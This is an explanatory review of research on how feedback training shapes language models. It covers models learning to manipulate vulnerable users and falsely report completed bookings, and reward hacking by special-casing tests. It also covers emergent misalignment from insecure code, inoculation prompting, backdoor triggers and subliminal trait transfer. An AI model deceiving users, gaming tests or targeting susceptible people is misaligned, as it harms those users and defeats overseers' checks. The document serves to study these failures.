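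In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) train a probe that uses a fine-tuned model's activity to estimate what feedback a text would have received. They then compare the estimate with the real feedback. In one test, the feedback came from a list of words that ten people had rated from very negative to very positive. A mismatch would show that the model hadn't learned the annotators' preferences accurately, but a model that had learned to predict the annotators perfectly, including their mistakes, would show no mismatch.

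### Targeting the users who reward harm

A model trained on users' own ratings often has information about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models in four settings.

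- In therapy-style conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure about trying something harmful. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings.
- In political conversations, users liked agreement.

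Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. In the booking conversations, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In the advice conversations, it left out the harmful consequences of what the user was considering.

In a second experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and respond appropriately to everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions didn't reveal who was gullible, as long as the two groups differed in some other way.

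The formula for the best RLHF policy helps explain why such a small group is enough. It sets the probabilities of replies to each prompt separately, using only the rewards for those replies. If a prompt shows which group the user belongs to, the group's size doesn't affect the best policy for that prompt. In practice, training still needs enough examples from the group to learn which replies the group rewards.

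Average approval would barely show the change. In a hypothetical example, 90% of susceptible users approve of encouragement and 30% approve of caution, while 10% of other users approve of encouragement and 80% approve of caution.

| Policy when 2% of users are susceptible | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Caution for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

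The targeted policy gets the highest approval, but by only 1.2 points, which makes it hard to detect from approval alone. Williams and colleagues found that public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too, with scores unchanged after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training reduced harm in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead started talking users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.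 The filter was less able to recognise this as harmful.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They designed the feedback to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. It shows that a model can learn to behave differently with the few users who reward harm. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe with paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about who will judge a reply and can only learn what works on annotators in general.

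### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model doesn't always copy its supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained larger language models on labels from smaller ones, which stood in for imperfect human supervisors. The larger models often became more accurate than the smaller ones.

This can happen only if the mistakes follow a pattern. In the earlier example, the annotator's 20 errors came from common misconceptions, so a model could learn to predict them. If they had been stray clicks, nothing in the questions would predict them, and a model predicting the annotator's answers would do no better than one giving the true answers.

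*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for regression, where a model predicts quantities instead of choosing categories. Under certain assumptions,

error of the strong model ≤ error of the supervisor − disagreement between them

The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement for a strong model that copies its supervisor exactly. It doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, but the same pattern appears in a simple example. If a supervisor gets a random 20% of such questions wrong, a model that learns the underlying rule disagrees with it on those 20% and gets every question right. But if the supervisor's mistakes all come from one misconception, a model that also learns the misconception always agrees with the supervisor and makes the same mistakes.

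The same work recommends stopping training before the strong model overfits to the supervisor's labels. It also finds that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

These results are encouraging about careless labelling, but less so about errors that many people share. Language models are trained on a lot of text by people with common misconceptions, so they may be able to predict human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. Learning from a fixed set of labels is also less risky than RL, which reinforces any new reply that exploits a supervisor's weakness. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RL made models better at persuading evaluators without making them more accurate.

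### Correct outcomes and unwanted reasoning

Removing every bad outcome from the training data may not be enough either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to cheat using only examples in which it hadn't cheated. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to return the expected answer for the wrong test's particular input instead of solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the developer didn't intend.

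Their procedure had three steps.

1. They told the model in the system prompt to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It cheated in 28% of its replies.
2. They drew ten replies to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. They also read many of the replies themselves and caught two or three cheats that the judging model had missed. This left 146 replies.
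3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these replies without the instruction to cheat.

After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same replies made cheating less common.

The researchers attribute the increase to the reasoning that the model writes before its final program. In one training reply, the problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test incorrectly listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered a workaround to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct program. In about 32% of the replies, the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong.

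Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on every token of a reply, so labelling an honest program as good also makes the reasoning before it more likely. If the reasoning has 200 tokens and the program has 30, most of the training is on text that nobody judged. Once the model has learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, that reasoning may lead it to cheat on some problems.

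To check whether the effect depended on the model learning from its own replies, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often before training. Every model still cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter, and not only some hidden property of text written by GPT-4o-mini.

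A more direct test would be to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Several readers suggested this, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable. The evidence so far comes from one small dataset and two versions of one task. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Their result is evidence that labelling every outcome correctly does not rule out reward hacking.

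### Broad change from narrow data

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on replies containing code with security flaws. According to the summary of their results in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

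Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the broad change. Training on insecure code didn't produce it either when the request gave an educational reason for wanting the code, such as preparing a lesson on security. The harmless purpose in the prompt prevented the effect, even though the replies still contained insecure code and had the same weight of +1.

Each training reply can be treated as evidence about what kind of assistant would write it. Suppose that before training, the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful are 1 to 1,000. If a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in its code 50% of the time and a helpful one only 1% of the time, each flawed reply multiplies the odds by 50. After two such replies, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user had asked for flawed code for a class, both kinds of assistant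 would supply it, so the odds wouldn't change. A neural network doesn't do this calculation, but the example shows how the same reply can support learning different rules depending on the request.

Models can become broadly misaligned even when their training replies are harmless. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found this after fine-tuning models on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues conjecture that the models treated the unusual tastes as a sign of bad intent. A developer who checked the training replies one at a time would have had little reason to reject them.

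### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues' method, inoculation prompting, builds on the same idea as the educational control. The developer adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, trains on the unchanged replies, and removes the prompt when people use the model.

In a first test on harmless traits, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples had no added prompt, the model learned both habits and carried them over to other subjects. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without them.

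Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This could work because a plus-one pushes less on replies that are already likely. If the model starts a reply in Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If it does so 99% of the time when the prompt tells it to, the push is 0.01. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, but capitals are still unlikely, so training still pushes towards them.

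Several checks support this explanation. Telling the model in a prompt that its code often contains a subtle error prevented broad misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors had no effect. In another test, the researchers first taught a model to write in capitals when called Alice and in Spanish when called Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

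The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. The models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Whether that is a success depends on whether the developer wanted the narrow behaviour.

This also helps explain the results of the cheating experiment. Azarbal and colleagues removed a prompt that had encouraged the reasoning in their training replies. Without it, that reasoning was more surprising to the model, so training would have changed the model more. Leaving the prompt in place worked like an inoculation. Training on honest replies without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest replies with it, but this is less striking because the prompt may have held cheating down in the second case. Cheating increased most when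 they trained on dishonest replies without the prompt.

An inoculated model may still show the unwanted behaviour in response to a related prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misalignment, although they hadn't used it in training and it doesn't ask for harmful answers on other subjects. The control models, trained on educational requests for insecure code, behaved similarly, which suggests that their training had also left some misalignment hidden. The researchers say they can't fully explain this.

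The method can also suppress things the developer wants to keep. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish prompt made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, though this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model. And the developer must be able to describe the unwanted trait. In one experiment, a secret trigger in the prompt made the model misbehave. An inoculation that mentioned "an unusual token" was enough to weaken the trigger's effect, but one that only called the model evil was much less effective. A developer who doesn't suspect that the labels favour false but persuasive arguments has no reason to write a prompt about them.

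### Traits passed on through numbers

Sometimes a model learns a trait that a person reading the training data can't find, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Ordinary SFT then trains a "student" model, without the prompt, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

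An annotator who checked these replies would find nothing wrong with them, and a filter for text about cats would remove none. The teacher's prompt slightly shifts its choice of digits, and that shift carries the preference. Nief and colleagues cite two papers on how this happens. Zur and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they excluded from the loss the digits that teacher and student would predict differently.

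Those links between tokens depend on a model's parameters, so researchers generally expect subliminal learning only when teacher and student come from the same base model. Azarbal and colleagues tried their 146 replies on other models, and the increase in cheating relative to ordinary training carried over. They concluded that subliminal learning couldn't be the whole explanation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. The same-base requirement offers limited protection in practice, since developers often train a model on text from an earlier version of itself.

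Nief and colleagues question how robust the effect is. They studied models trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction. For a matrix of parameters W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction and r is its rank, which limits how many independent directions of change it can contain. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

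In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student's preference was strongest at intermediate ranks. For wolves, the original model mentioned the animal in 8.9% of its answers.

| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The rank that produced the strongest effect differed between animals, and for dolphins there was no effect at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student in the table was trained and tested with the same prompt, which introduced it as Qwen. At rank 32, testing the student with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT reduced the share from 50.4% to 19.9%, and testing it without a system prompt reduced the share to 12.9%.

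Nief and colleagues also tested Gemma 3, where they found the effect, and Llama 3.1, where they didn't. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, which seems right for the open models they tested. But LoRA is a common method, so an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still reach models in use. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models.
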